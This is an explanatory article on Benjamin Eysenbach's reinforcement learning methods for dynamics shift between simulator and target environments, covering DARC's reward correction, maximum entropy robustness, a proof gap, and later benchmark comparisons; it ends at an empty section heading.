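# Benjamin Eysenbach on robustness to dynamics shift and model-policy mismatch

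## The problem: practising in one environment and acting in another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent often has to practise outside the environment where it will be used, usually in a simulator, because mistakes in the intended environment cost money or endanger people. What it learns may then fail if the new environment responds differently to its actions. Benjamin Eysenbach and co-authors published two methods for this problem. DARC changes the reward in the practice environment, and MnM trains a model of the environment together with the agent's behaviour.

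Eysenbach was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and also held a post at Google Brain when the papers first appeared in 2020 and 2021. He joined Princeton in 2023 and is now an assistant professor of computer science there, according to Princeton University's *Ben Eysenbach receives NSF CAREER award* (2026).

### States, policies and dynamics

At each step, the agent observes a state s, such as a car's position and speed, and chooses an action a, such as a turn of the wheel. It chooses according to its policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The agent also receives a reward r(s, a) at each step.

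A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less: Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where the discount factor γ is below 1. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the randomness in the dynamics and the policy.

In *Maintaining the illusion of reality*, Eysenbach (2020) uses the example of a driver who practises on a dry racetrack, where accelerating hard and cutting corners work well. On an icy public road, the same driving may send the car off the road or into oncoming traffic. The racetrack is the source domain, where the agent practises, and the icy road is the target domain, where it must perform.

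*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) states the problem formally. A source domain and a target domain share their states, actions, rewards and starting conditions, and differ only in their dynamics. The agent may practise freely in the source but has only a small number of interactions with the target, and it must find a policy that earns a high return in the target. In the driving example, the wheel turns the same way on both surfaces and arriving safely is worth the same, but the probability that a given turn at a given speed keeps the car in its lane is different.

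The source domain is attractive because experience there is quick and cheap to collect. A simulator can produce a year of driving in an hour, as Eysenbach notes, while a single "inexpensive" research robot arm costs 10,000 to 30,000 dollars. The source domain can also be physical, such as a farm of robot arms or a closed test site for self-driving cars.

Engineers already had two common ways of dealing with dynamics shift. System identification uses observed data to tune a simulator's parameters, such as friction, until it behaves like the target environment. This requires parameters that can represent the real difference between the two. Domain randomisation trains one policy across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, but someone must choose which parameters vary and over what range. A designer who never thought of ice would probably not vary tyre grip enough.

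### A wrong simulator and an exploited model

The practice environment may be a simulator that somebody else built. Its dynamics are wrong in places, and the agent cannot fix them, so it can only learn to avoid behaviour that depends on the errors. Eysenbach and colleagues designed DARC for this case.

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent builds its own practice environment. It records transitions in the real environment, fits a model q(s′ | s, a) to them, and trains its policy on transitions drawn from that model. The errors here can change during training, because the model changes. They are also more dangerous than random errors, because policy training searches for high return and so favours actions whose return the model overestimates. For example, if the model has been fitted to very few fast corners on ice and wrongly predicts that the car holds the road, training will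 favour fast corners. This is called model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning.

More accurate models reduce the problem but seldom remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable when there are two policies that the model and reality rank in opposite order. The paper proves that, if policies may change from one time step to the next, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies as reality does, or either the model or reality assigns every policy the same value. A similar result holds for large sets of ordinary policies. The theorem proves that a misranked pair exists, but not that training will find it. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a weaker form of safety holds.

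The way people train the model creates a further difficulty. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that gives the highest probability to the recorded transitions. The simulation lemma provides a theoretical reason for this choice, because it bounds the error in a policy's estimated return by the error of the model. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a version in which the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 that factor is 10,000, so the guarantee is loose even for a good model. The bound also has a second term, which grows as the new policy moves away from the policy that collected the data, and the purpose of training is usually to move away from that policy.

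Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Objective mismatch means that the model is trained for predictive accuracy, but what matters is the return of the resulting policy. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half cheetah, a simulated running robot. When they scored the models on data from across the whole state space, likelihood and reward showed no clear relation. On data from expert trajectories, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward.

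In another experiment, they deliberately searched for a model with a high likelihood that led to poor reward. By adjusting only the last layer of a cartpole model, they cut the reward from 176 to 98 while slightly improving the model's likelihood. The experiment does not measure how often such models arise in ordinary training, but it shows that checking the likelihood would not reveal one. Conversely, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that a model with large errors may still yield a good policy if the errors lie in states the policy never visits. Their method, MnM, trains the model and the policy on a single objective.

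### Measuring the gap between two sets of dynamics

Both methods need a measure of how far practice departs from reality, and both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions q and p it is

D(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)],

the average log ratio of the two, taken over outcomes drawn from q. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and swapping q and p generally changes the value.

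Suppose a car taking a corner fast stays in its lane with probability 0.9 on the racetrack and 0.3 on ice. With the racetrack as q and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. The divergence is averaged over practice, so outcomes that are common there but rare in reality make it large, and an outcome that occurs in practice but is impossible in reality makes it infinite. Situations the agent never enters in practice add nothing, so a driver who always corners slowly only needs the simulator to be right about slow corners.

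This calculation used known probabilities. In a real problem nobody knows the target dynamics, and learning them from a little data is what causes trouble. Both methods avoid this by using a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a transition came from one data source rather than the other.

Take 100 fast corners from each surface. The car stays in its lane 90 times on the racetrack and 30 times on ice, so of the 120 corners where it stayed, a quarter came from ice. The best possible classifier therefore gives "ice" a probability of C = 0.25 for such a corner. The odds are C/(1 − C) = 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, which is also the ratio of the two transition probabilities, 0.3/0.9. In general, when both data sets contain the same states and actions equally often,

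C/(1 − C) = p_target(s′ | s, a) / p_source(s′ | s, a).

If one data set contains more fast corners than the other, the odds reflect that imbalance. A second classifier, which receives only the state and the action, measures the imbalance, and dividing the first classifier's odds by the second's removes it. Eysenbach argues that this is easier than learning the dynamics, because a classifier has a single yes-or-no output while a dynamics model must predict every component of the next state. However, a classifier trained on little target data can be badly wrong, which makes the ratio wrong too.

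Wei and colleagues describe a method that uses these ratios to reweight returns from practice, but they note that multiplying the ratios of many steps can make the estimate vary wildly on long trajectories. Eysenbach's methods instead add the logarithm of the ratio to the reward. In the cornering example, this term is about −1.10 when the car stays in its lane and +1.95 when it skids. Its average over practice is −0.79, the negative of the KL divergence, so a policy that maximises the new reward also keeps the divergence down.

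### How much robustness comes without target data

A standard algorithm already gives some protection against changed dynamics, with no data from the target domain at all. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning rewards the policy for acting at random as well as for doing the task. It maximises

J = E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ))],

where H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. The entropy coefficient α sets how much randomness is worth relative to reward. The resulting policy spreads its choices where several actions do about equally well and becomes more precise where a mistake would be costly.

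*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) illustrates the effect with a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a policy that used one route, while maximum entropy reinforcement learning produced one that used many. The researchers then placed an obstacle that wasn't there during training between the puck and the goal. The ordinary policy almost always hit it, but the maximum entropy policy often went around.

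Other researchers had already observed such robustness, and the paper contributed a proof. The proof concerns worst-case return, where an imagined adversary chooses from a set of altered dynamics those under which the policy does worst. Domain randomisation instead optimises an average over environments. Eysenbach (2021) notes in the companion article, *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems*, that a policy with the best average may do very badly in a small fraction of those environments.

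The theorem applies to episodes of T steps with positive rewards. To be robust for a reward r, the agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H[s′ | s, a].

The logarithm makes very low rewards weigh heavily. The second term is the entropy of the next state, and it favours places where the dynamics are already noisy, which should leave the adversary less to exploit. Eysenbach and Levine set α = 1 and prove that

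min J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp(J(π; p, r̄) + log T),

where p is the training dynamics and the minimum runs over all altered dynamics p̃ in the set. Raising the right-hand side, which ordinary training can do, raises a floor under the left-hand side. The left-hand side still includes the entropy bonus. A corollary gives the same floor for the plain return, with an adversary who may alter the rewards as well.

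The proof first rewrites the return under altered dynamics as a return under the training dynamics, with each trajectory weighted by the ratio of p̃ to p. Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality turns that weight into an added reward of log p̃ − log p at each step, so a change in dynamics becomes a change in reward. The last step shows that the policy's entropy and the next-state entropy account for the largest loss an adversary with a limited budget can cause. The log ratio has the same form as the term DARC adds to the reward, but in the theorem an adversary chooses p̃, whereas DARC estimates it from target data.

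The adversary's budget, ε, limits the average change along the policy's trajectories, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many. For discrete actions, Eysenbach and Levine show that ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy per step. The guarantee therefore covers a larger set of changes when the policy is more random, so the practical advice is to raise the entropy coefficient.

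The experiments mostly support this. When the researchers knocked the puck aside mid-episode, only the policy with the largest coefficient coped with the bigger disturbances. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst hole position within a given distance. Eysenbach reports that with shifts of up to 2 centimetres, the maximum entropy policy succeeded in 95% of trials and the ordinary policy almost never did. Both failed at larger shifts.

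Eysenbach and Levine stress that maximum entropy training is not guaranteed to be robust for the reward it maximises. Training on r in the usual way gives a guarantee for a different reward, the one whose pessimistic version is r. Computing the pessimistic reward r̄ properly requires the next-state entropy, which is hard to estimate unless the noise is the same everywhere. The protection also appears only with relatively large entropy coefficients, which take weight away from the task.

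The set of altered dynamics is also oddly shaped. In a worked example with Gaussian noise, the adversary may shift the average next state only if it also increases the noise, because a pure shift would exceed any finite budget. In that example, the guarantee would not cover a road that pulls the car steadily to the left without adding randomness. Eysenbach and Levine leave open whether the result extends to the sets used in other work on robustness, such as those defined by KL divergence.

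Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) argue in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that policy entropy typically spreads randomness along one dominant path, so a large obstacle across that path can make the agent fail completely. This qualifies the puck example, where enough of the random routes happened to clear the barrier. They also prove that no bonus that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics can equal the worst-case return over a set of altered dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem is consistent with this because it gives only a lower bound, but that bound may be far below the true worst-case return. Because training uses no data from the target environment, the randomness is the same whether the road ahead has ice, gravel or a strong side wind.

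## How DARC corrects the reward in the simulator

DARC uses a small amount of data from the target environment to find where the simulator is wrong, and it lowers the reward for behaviour that depends on those errors. If the target environment contains a wall that the simulator lacks, the agent can still drive through that spot in the simulator, but it loses so much reward there that it learns to go around.

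### Deriving the corrected reward

Eysenbach and colleagues begin with the trajectories that a good agent would produce in the target domain. They give each trajectory τ a probability that depends on how likely the target dynamics make it and how much reward it collects:

p(τ) ∝ p₁(s₁) ∏ p_target(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · exp(Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)).

Here p₁ is the distribution of starting states. Each extra unit of return multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, or about 2.7.

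During practice, the agent produces trajectories from a different distribution, which depends on the source dynamics and the policy:

q(τ) = p₁(s₁) ∏ p_source(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ).

The agent controls only π. DARC looks for the policy that makes the KL divergence D(q ‖ p) as small as possible. In the log ratio of q to p, the starting-state terms cancel and the products become sums, which leaves

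D(q ‖ p) = −E_q[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ)) + Δr(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] + c,

Δr(s, a, s′) = log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a).

The constant c does not depend on the policy, so minimising the divergence means maximising the sum in the square brackets. Reward plus entropy is the maximum entropy objective with α = 1. DARC can therefore add Δr to every reward in the simulator and run an existing maximum entropy method. If the two domains have the same dynamics, Δr is zero and DARC reduces to the ordinary method.

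Δr can be positive for a single transition, but its average over the simulator's outcomes is minus the KL divergence, so it never raises an action's expected reward. Eysenbach says the aim is for the next state to provide no information about whether the agent is in the source or the target domain.

The objective compares the policy's trajectories in the simulator with good trajectories in reality, but the policy will eventually act in reality, where the same actions may lead to different states. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) make this their main objection to DARC in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*. They add a second stage where a new policy learns to reproduce the DARC policy's sequences of states from the source domain in the target domain. The new policy imitates states because copying the actions would give back the DARC policy.

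### Estimating the correction with two classifiers

DARC estimates Δr with the two classifiers from the driving example. The transition classifier receives s, a and s′, and the state-action classifier receives only s and a. By Bayes' rule, their odds are related as follows:

P(target | s, a, s′) / P(source | s, a, s′) = [p_target(s′ | s, a) / p_source(s′ | s, a)] × [P(target | s, a) / P(source | s, a)].

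The logarithm of a classifier's odds is called its logit. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Δr = logit of the transition classifier − logit of the state-action classifier.

Suppose the agent has taken an action in a given state 1,000 times in the source and 100 times in the target. One particular next state followed 800 times in the source (a probability of 0.8) and 10 times in the target (a probability of 0.1). An ideal transition classifier has a logit of log(10/800) = −4.38, and an ideal state-action classifier has a logit of log(100/1,000) = −2.30. The difference is −2.08, which is log(0.1/0.8), the correct value of Δr.

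Suppose another next state followed the same action with probability 0.1 in both domains, so it appears 100 times in the source data and 10 times in the target data. The simulator models this transition correctly, so the agent should receive no penalty. Both logits are −2.30, and their difference is zero. With the transition classifier alone, the agent would lose 2.30 units of reward only because the source data contain more examples of that state and action. It would also receive an undeserved bonus wherever the target data contain more.

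Because only the difference between the two classifiers' logits matters, Eysenbach and colleagues build the transition classifier by adding another neural network's output to the state-action classifier's output. When DARC takes the difference, the state-action part cancels, leaving the added network's contribution, which is Δr.

Training repeats this cycle:

1. Run the current policy in the source domain and store the transitions.
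2. For every ten steps in the source, take one step in the target and store that transition separately.
3. Update both classifiers on transitions from the two stores.
4. Compute Δr for the source transitions and add it to their rewards.
5. Update the policy on the source transitions with a maximum entropy algorithm.

For the last step, the experiments used the algorithm from *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). Only the classifiers train on transitions from the target domain, so the agent does not need to observe rewards there.

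Because there are so few target transitions, a classifier can easily memorise them instead of learning what distinguishes the domains. To counter this, Eysenbach and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the classifiers' inputs during training. On most tasks they also trained the agent without Δr for the first 100,000 steps, which made training slightly more stable. They usually took one target step for every ten source steps, a ratio they did not tune, but took one for every 30 on a task with a hidden obstacle.

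Later methods have reused the correction in other settings. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) applies it when the agent can learn only from fixed data sets. In one of its examples, a treatment policy for a patient with few medical records might learn from other patients who have the same condition but respond differently. *DADiff* (2026) measures the difference in dynamics with diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It uses the result either to modify rewards or to select source data to train on. On two simulated robots, one without thighs and one with an enlarged head, the version that modified rewards failed severely, while the version that selected data did well.

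### How the size of the reward changes the result

Δr is the logarithm of a probability ratio, so it stays the same if a designer triples every reward in the task. Tripling the rewards can therefore change which policy is best in DARC, though it would not in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that succeeds with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.01 in reality, or a detour that works equally well in both. The shortcut pays 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the detour always pays 7. The expected correction for the shortcut is

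0.9 × log(0.01/0.9) + 0.1 × log(0.99/0.1) = −3.82.

A maximum entropy policy with α = 1 chooses each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, which gives these results:

| Reward for shortcut and detour | Score of shortcut | Score of detour | Probability of taking the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 9 − 3.82 = 5.18 | 7 | 14% |
| 30 and 21 | 27 − 3.82 = 23.18 | 21 | 90% |

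With the larger rewards, the robot usually takes a route that in reality fails 99 times in 100. The classifiers in this example are perfect, so better estimates of Δr would not help.

*Soft Actor-Critic* had already found that maximum entropy learning is particularly sensitive to reward scale, because the scale determines how random the policy is. In DARC, the scale also determines how much simulator error the agent will accept in exchange for reward. Eysenbach and colleagues note that one could adjust the weight on Δr according to how much the policy exploits the simulator, but they leave this to future work.

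The correction also cannot help when every action has the same error, because it lowers every score equally. In Eysenbach and colleagues' example of this, an archer practises outdoors, where the wind usually pushes arrows to the right, and competes indoors without wind. The best angle is about 0.8 degrees to the left outdoors and straight ahead indoors. With the wind settings in the paper, the KL divergence is about 9.4 at every angle. The average corrected reward is therefore the average outdoor reward minus about 9.4, so it is still highest at the best outdoor angle.

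The paper's plot still shows the corrected reward leading to the indoor angle. Eysenbach and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward, and they report that the plain average gave no meaningful results. They suggest that the average may be too loose a lower bound on this logarithm. A more specific reason is that the divergence is constant, so the correction shifts the average equally for every angle and doesn't change which one is best. DARC trains on the average, so in this task it would keep aiming to the left.

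Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experiments in *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They found that DARC worked well when the differences were sharp, such as a broken joint, but poorly when the simulator was slightly wrong everywhere. Eysenbach and colleagues likewise report that DARC worked best on tasks with many possible strategies, only some of which failed in the target domain.

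### What the guarantee requires

DARC has a theorem about how well its policy performs in the target domain. The theorem requires two conditions, one about the dynamics and one about the best target policy.

The condition on the dynamics is that every transition that is possible in the target must also be possible in the source:

p_target(s′ | s, a) > 0 ⇒ p_source(s′ | s, a) > 0.

DARC assumes that any transition possible in reality is also possible in the simulator. Otherwise, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, the best real-world behaviour might be impossible to practise there. The simulator may also allow transitions that cannot happen in reality.

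This requirement is strong for a deterministic simulator. If each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state, the target must produce that same next state, so the two domains must have identical dynamics. Eysenbach and colleagues identify the need for a sufficiently random source as the method's main limitation, and they propose adding noise to the simulator or combining several simulators.

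Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, call the condition "full support" and argue that it rarely holds in practice. For example, a self-driving car may meet kinds of places and weather that its simulator does not cover. When the condition fails, their bound on the difference between a policy's source and target returns has an extra term, which depends on the value of outcomes the simulator lacks.

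DARC's correction does not depend on that value. Suppose a car always stays on the road in the simulator, but in reality stays on it with probability 0.3 and otherwise skids. The simulator never produces a skid, so the agent only receives the correction for staying on the road, log 0.3 = −1.20. The penalty is the same whether the skid ends in soft snow or in a river. Le Pham Van and colleagues try to fill such gaps by favouring source transitions that resemble target ones and by blending source and target transitions into artificial ones.

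The other condition, which the paper calls Assumption 1, concerns the policy π* that earns the most reward in the target domain. Its expected return must be similar in both domains:

|E_source,π*[Σ r] − E_target,π*[Σ r]| ≤ 2 R_max √(ε/2).

R_max is the largest return of any trajectory, including the entropy bonus. ε is a limit on the KL divergence between source and target dynamics, summed over the steps of an episode and averaged over the policy's episodes in the simulator. Users don't set ε directly. The DARC policy maximises reward plus entropy minus this divergence, so it has the highest reward plus entropy of any policy whose divergence is no larger than its own. ε is therefore equal to the DARC policy's divergence.

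Under these conditions, Theorem 4.1 gives a lower limit on the DARC policy's performance in the target domain, with J_target as the expected return there including the entropy bonus:

J_target(π_DARC) ≥ J_target(π*) − 4 R_max √(ε/2).

In this inequality, π* is the policy that is best when the entropy bonus counts as well.

The permitted loss is large even for a small ε. It is 28% of R_max at ε = 0.01 and all of R_max at ε = 1/8. If returns cannot be negative, no policy can lose more than R_max, so the theorem guarantees nothing when ε is 1/8 or more. Because ε limits the total divergence over an episode, ε = 1/8 allows an average of only 0.000125 per step over 1,000 steps, while a single fast corner in the earlier driving example has a divergence of 0.79.

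The theorem also concerns the policy that maximises the exact corrected reward. It does not cover errors in the classifiers or how many target transitions are needed to train them.

### A gap in the proof

The proof in the paper's appendix relies on a lemma about policies with a divergence of at most ε. For such a policy, Pinsker's inequality limits how much trajectory probabilities can differ between the two domains. No trajectory has a return above R_max, so the policy's source and target returns can differ by at most b = 2 R_max √(ε/2).

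If the DARC policy and π* both have a divergence of at most ε, then the DARC policy does at least as well as π* in the source, by the definition of ε. Moving to the target lowers the DARC policy's return by at most b and raises that of π* by at most b. The DARC policy therefore falls short of π* by at most 2b in the target, which is the loss in the theorem.

This requires π* to have a divergence of at most ε. Assumption 1 does not guarantee this, contrary to the proof, because it only requires π* to earn similar returns in both domains. The lemma shows that a small divergence leads to similar returns, but the proof relies on the converse, which is false.

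A simple counterexample, not taken from the paper, shows how the theorem can fail. A robot makes a single choice between putting a parcel on a shelf, which earns 10 in both domains, and leaving it on the floor, which earns 3 in both. The simulator matches reality exactly if the robot leaves the parcel on the floor. If the robot uses the shelf, the parcel lands at the left end in the simulator and at the right end in reality. If its position varies by about a centimetre in each case and the two landing points are 9 centimetres apart, the KL divergence is about 40.

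Both conditions hold. Positions are normally distributed, so every landing point is possible in both domains, however unlikely. The best target policy, which uses the shelf, also earns the same return in both. DARC scores the shelf at 10 − 40 = −30 and the floor at 3, so it almost always leaves the parcel on the floor. The divergence of that policy is practically zero, and so is ε. By the theorem, the loss should then be less than 0.001, but it is about 7.

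The theorem becomes correct if Assumption 1 requires π* to have a divergence of at most ε. The parcel example then violates the assumption, and the rest of the proof needs no change. Guo and colleagues use this stronger assumption when they describe DARC. They also show that without it the error has no simple bound, because the bound then includes the unknown divergence of π* and the difference between π* and the DARC policy.

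Eysenbach and colleagues call their original assumption "lightweight", but Guo and colleagues call the stronger one "stringent" and expect it to fail when the dynamics shift is large. The stronger assumption requires the best policy for reality to depend on the simulator's errors no more than the DARC policy does. An engineer cannot check this in advance, because both the best policy and its divergence depend on the unknown target dynamics.

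## What tests of DARC found

### Broken joints and a hidden wall

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on four tasks with simulated robots. In three of them, the robot works normally in the source domain, but in the target domain one joint gets no torque, whatever the policy commands. These three robots were an arm that reaches for a goal (the reacher), the half cheetah, and the ant, a four-legged robot whose state consists of 111 numbers. For each robot, the researchers disabled the joint whose loss most harmed a policy trained only in the source domain, so ignoring the shift is especially harmful in these tasks.

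In the fourth task, the half cheetah earns reward for speed in either direction. Running backwards is easier to learn, but the target domain has a wall about 3 metres behind the robot that the source domain lacks.

The researchers compared DARC with eight other methods:

- ordinary reinforcement learning in the source domain only
- ordinary reinforcement learning in the target domain only
- the same, with ten updates per target step instead of one
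- training in the source, then fine-tuning in the target
- importance weighting, which weights each source transition by the probability ratio
- PETS and MBPO, two model-based methods
- MATL, a 2017 method that also uses a classifier to change the reward

On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the final return of ordinary training in the target domain while using 5 to 10 times less target data. Training only in the source domain gave much worse results on all four.

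DARC had less of an advantage over some simpler methods. Fine-tuning did as well as DARC on the reacher and the half cheetah with a broken joint, and on the reacher the extra updates in the target also worked well. PETS and MBPO did well on the same two robots but poorly on the ant. This fits Eysenbach's argument that a classifier is easier to learn than a dynamics model, although the researchers ran both model-based methods with default settings. They repeated most experiments with only three random seeds, enough to reveal large differences between methods but not small ones.

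The wall task breaks the support condition, because the robot can bounce off the wall only in the target domain. DARC still succeeded, probably because the best target policy runs forwards and never touches the wall, so the agent doesn't need to practise collisions.

### Which parts of the method matter

Eysenbach and colleagues removed parts of DARC to see what each contributed. Without the state-action classifier, returns on the broken reacher were considerably lower. DARC also did poorly with too little or too much noise in the classifiers' inputs.

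They also recorded Δr during training on the broken reacher. For the first 100,000 steps they left the correction out of the reward, and Δr fell steadily as the agent learned to rely on the joint that does not work in the target domain. Once they added the correction, Δr rose, reaching zero after about a million steps. The agent's return in the target domain started to improve only after they added the correction.

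A small gridworld experiment shows why the classifiers need the action as an input. In one cell, "up" and "down" have opposite effects in the two domains. The training data came from a policy that chose actions at random, so the agent moved up from that cell equally often in both domains. MATL's classifier receives the state and the next state but not the action, so it could not tell the domains apart. DARC succeeded in 80% of trials and MATL in none.

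### A humanoid that learns not to fall

In another experiment, the two domains differ only in when an episode ends. In the source, a simulated humanoid practises for 300 steps, even if it falls over. In the target, the episode ends as soon as it falls. Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to a robot that can practise freely in a cushioned room but in the real world has to be stopped before it does something unsafe. The task reward is zero throughout.

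DARC's correction also accounts for differences in when episodes end, because termination is part of the dynamics. Episodes often continue after the robot falls in the source but never in the target, so Δr is strongly negative after a fall. The DARC policy learned to stay upright for nearly the whole episode, while policies trained on the zero reward alone fell immediately. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that safety "may emerge automatically from DARC", without a reward designed for it.

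One simulated task is weak evidence for this. Because the task reward is zero, the agent loses no reward by standing still. In a task with large rewards for risky movement, the reward could outweigh the estimated penalty, as it did for the delivery robot with the larger rewards. The comparison policies were not rewarded for standing, so DARC's better result is unsurprising.

DARC also penalises differences between the domains rather than danger itself. If both domains ended the episode at a fall, or neither did, Δr would be zero and nothing would train the robot to stay upright. The classifiers can learn that falls end episodes in the target domain only if the robot falls there during training.

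### When the simulated robot is the damaged one

In the 2021 broken-joint tasks, the source robot could make every movement that the target robot could. Guo and colleagues reversed the setup, so that the source robot had the broken joint and the target robot was intact.

This violates the support condition because commands that move the joint in the target never move it in the source, so the agent cannot practise anything that requires the joint. Strictly, the 2021 tasks also break the condition, because a joint can receive a command and not move only in the target. That does little harm, because the best target policy can send the broken joint no torque without performing worse, and with no torque the two domains behave identically.

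For the ant and the walker2d, a two-legged robot, Guo and colleagues froze the joint only 80% of the time. With a permanent freeze, DARC's return in the target was close to zero. Under the partial freeze, every commanded movement is still possible in the source, so the support condition holds. Assumption 1 fails, however, because a policy that depends on the joint gets a much lower return in the source than in the target.

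Guo and colleagues also tested changes in gravity and density. The table shows average returns for the broken source and for a target with 1.5 times the normal gravity. DARAIL is their own method, and the last column shows the return they list as optimal.

| Shift and robot | DARC in source | DARC in target | DARAIL in target | Listed optimum in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken source, half cheetah | 6,995 | 4,133 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
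| Broken source, ant | 5,197 | 4,280 | 5,357 | 6,183 |
| Broken source, walker2d | 3,896 | 2,669 | 4,366 | 3,899 |
| Broken source, reacher | −11.2 | −26.3 | −13.7 | −7.2 |
| Gravity × 1.5, half cheetah | 4,897 | 653 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
| Gravity × 1.5, ant | 2,170 | 1,587 | 3,472 | 5,320 |
| Gravity × 1.5, walker2d | 4,130 | 257 | 4,409 | 4,254 |
| Gravity × 1.5, reacher | −17.2 | −55.3 | −9.5 | −8.3 |

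With the broken source, the DARC policy lost between 18% and 41% of its return on the three walking robots when it moved to the target. Under stronger gravity, it lost 87% on the half cheetah and 94% on the walker2d. Gravity affects almost every transition, so a policy cannot avoid it the way it can avoid using one joint. When the density was halved or raised by half, the half cheetah kept about 95% of its return, while the walker2d lost 68% and 77% respectively.

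Guo and colleagues found that with a broken source, DARC learned an arbitrary command for the frozen joint. The command has no effect in the source, but in the target it moves the joint and hurts performance. An exact correction Δr should have prevented this, because it penalises any command that moves the joint in only one domain. The drop in performance therefore seems to come partly from a poor estimate of Δr, not only from the violated assumptions.

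In another experiment consistent with this, Guo and colleagues multiplied Δr by 1.5 or 2. The gap between source and target returns usually shrank, but the target return also fell. More target data did not help either. With 2.5 times as much, DARC's target return on the half cheetah went from 4,133 to 4,037. When they repeated the 2021 arrangement, with an intact source and a broken target, DARC sent almost no torque to the dead joint and earned similar returns in both domains.

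### Imitating the DARC policy's states

In DARAIL's second stage, a new policy imitates the states that the DARC policy visits in the source. A discriminator, which is another classifier, estimates the probability D that a pair of successive states came from the new policy and not from DARC. The new policy trains mostly on source transitions, with this reward:

R = −log D + ρ (r + log D), where ρ = p_target(s′ | s, a) / p_source(s′ | s, a).

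If a transition is equally likely in both domains, ρ is 1 and R is the true reward r. If a source transition almost never happens in the target, ρ is close to 0 and R is close to −log D, which is high when the states look like DARC's. On the ant with a broken source, a version that relied on imitation alone scored 3,239, while DARAIL, which also uses the true reward, scored 5,357.

DARAIL scored higher than DARC in the target environment in all eight rows of the table, but DARC scored higher on the ant with halved gravity (2,058 against 990) and with 1.5 times the density (5,961 against 5,193). DARAIL also uses more target data, because it trains DARC first. When Guo and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of target data on the ant with a broken source, the gap narrowed, with DARAIL scoring 4,752 and DARC 4,342. That gap is smaller than the variation between DARAIL's own runs.

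The same three ant averages for DARC and DARAIL appear under both stronger gravity and halved density, which suggests a copying error. DARAIL also exceeds the listed optimum on the walker2d, so that optimum is not a true maximum.

Importance weighting, which had done poorly in the 2021 tests, did better than DARC on three of the four broken-source tasks. On the half cheetah it scored 6,934, close to DARAIL's 7,067. Its results depended heavily on the limits that Guo and colleagues set on the weights, while DARAIL's were less sensitive to them.

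The error bound for DARAIL replaces DARC's assumption about the best target policy with an upper limit on ρ. That limit still requires the support condition, because ρ is infinite for a transition that is possible only in the target. The proof also assumes that the ideal DARC policy gets as much reward in the source as the best policy gets in the target, which may be impossible if the source robot has a broken joint.

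### A common benchmark

Researchers had usually tested each new method in their own environments, which made the results hard to compare. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a shared benchmark, *ODRL*. It includes walking robots with altered friction, gravity, joint ranges or body shapes; an ant that must navigate altered mazes; and a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom. In the main comparison, each method had a million steps in the source environment and 100,000 in the target, with five random seeds.

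No method did best on every task, and all of them failed in the mazes. PAR, which lowers rewards according to how differently a learned encoder represents the two domains, did best on the walking robots but failed on the hand. Only DARC and an importance-weighted version of soft actor-critic did comparatively well on the hand tasks, which involved a pen and a door. Lyu and colleagues used DARC to collect the benchmark's data for the hand, because soft actor-critic had learned nothing useful after 5 million steps of training directly in the target domain.

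DARC did badly on an ant with shortened legs. On an ant with half the normal friction, it learned a policy that did fairly well in the source but poorly in the target, the same pattern Guo and colleagues had found.

Lyu and colleagues were surprised by how well soft actor-critic did under many kinds of shift when they trained it on source and target data together, without correcting for the shift. This may be because it learns directly from target transitions and their rewards, while DARC, in its original form, uses target transitions only to train its classifiers. They also used largely the same settings for every task, which they say partly explains some of the poor results. Their entropy coefficient was 0.2, whereas the derivation of DARC uses 1.

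### Learning from fixed data sets

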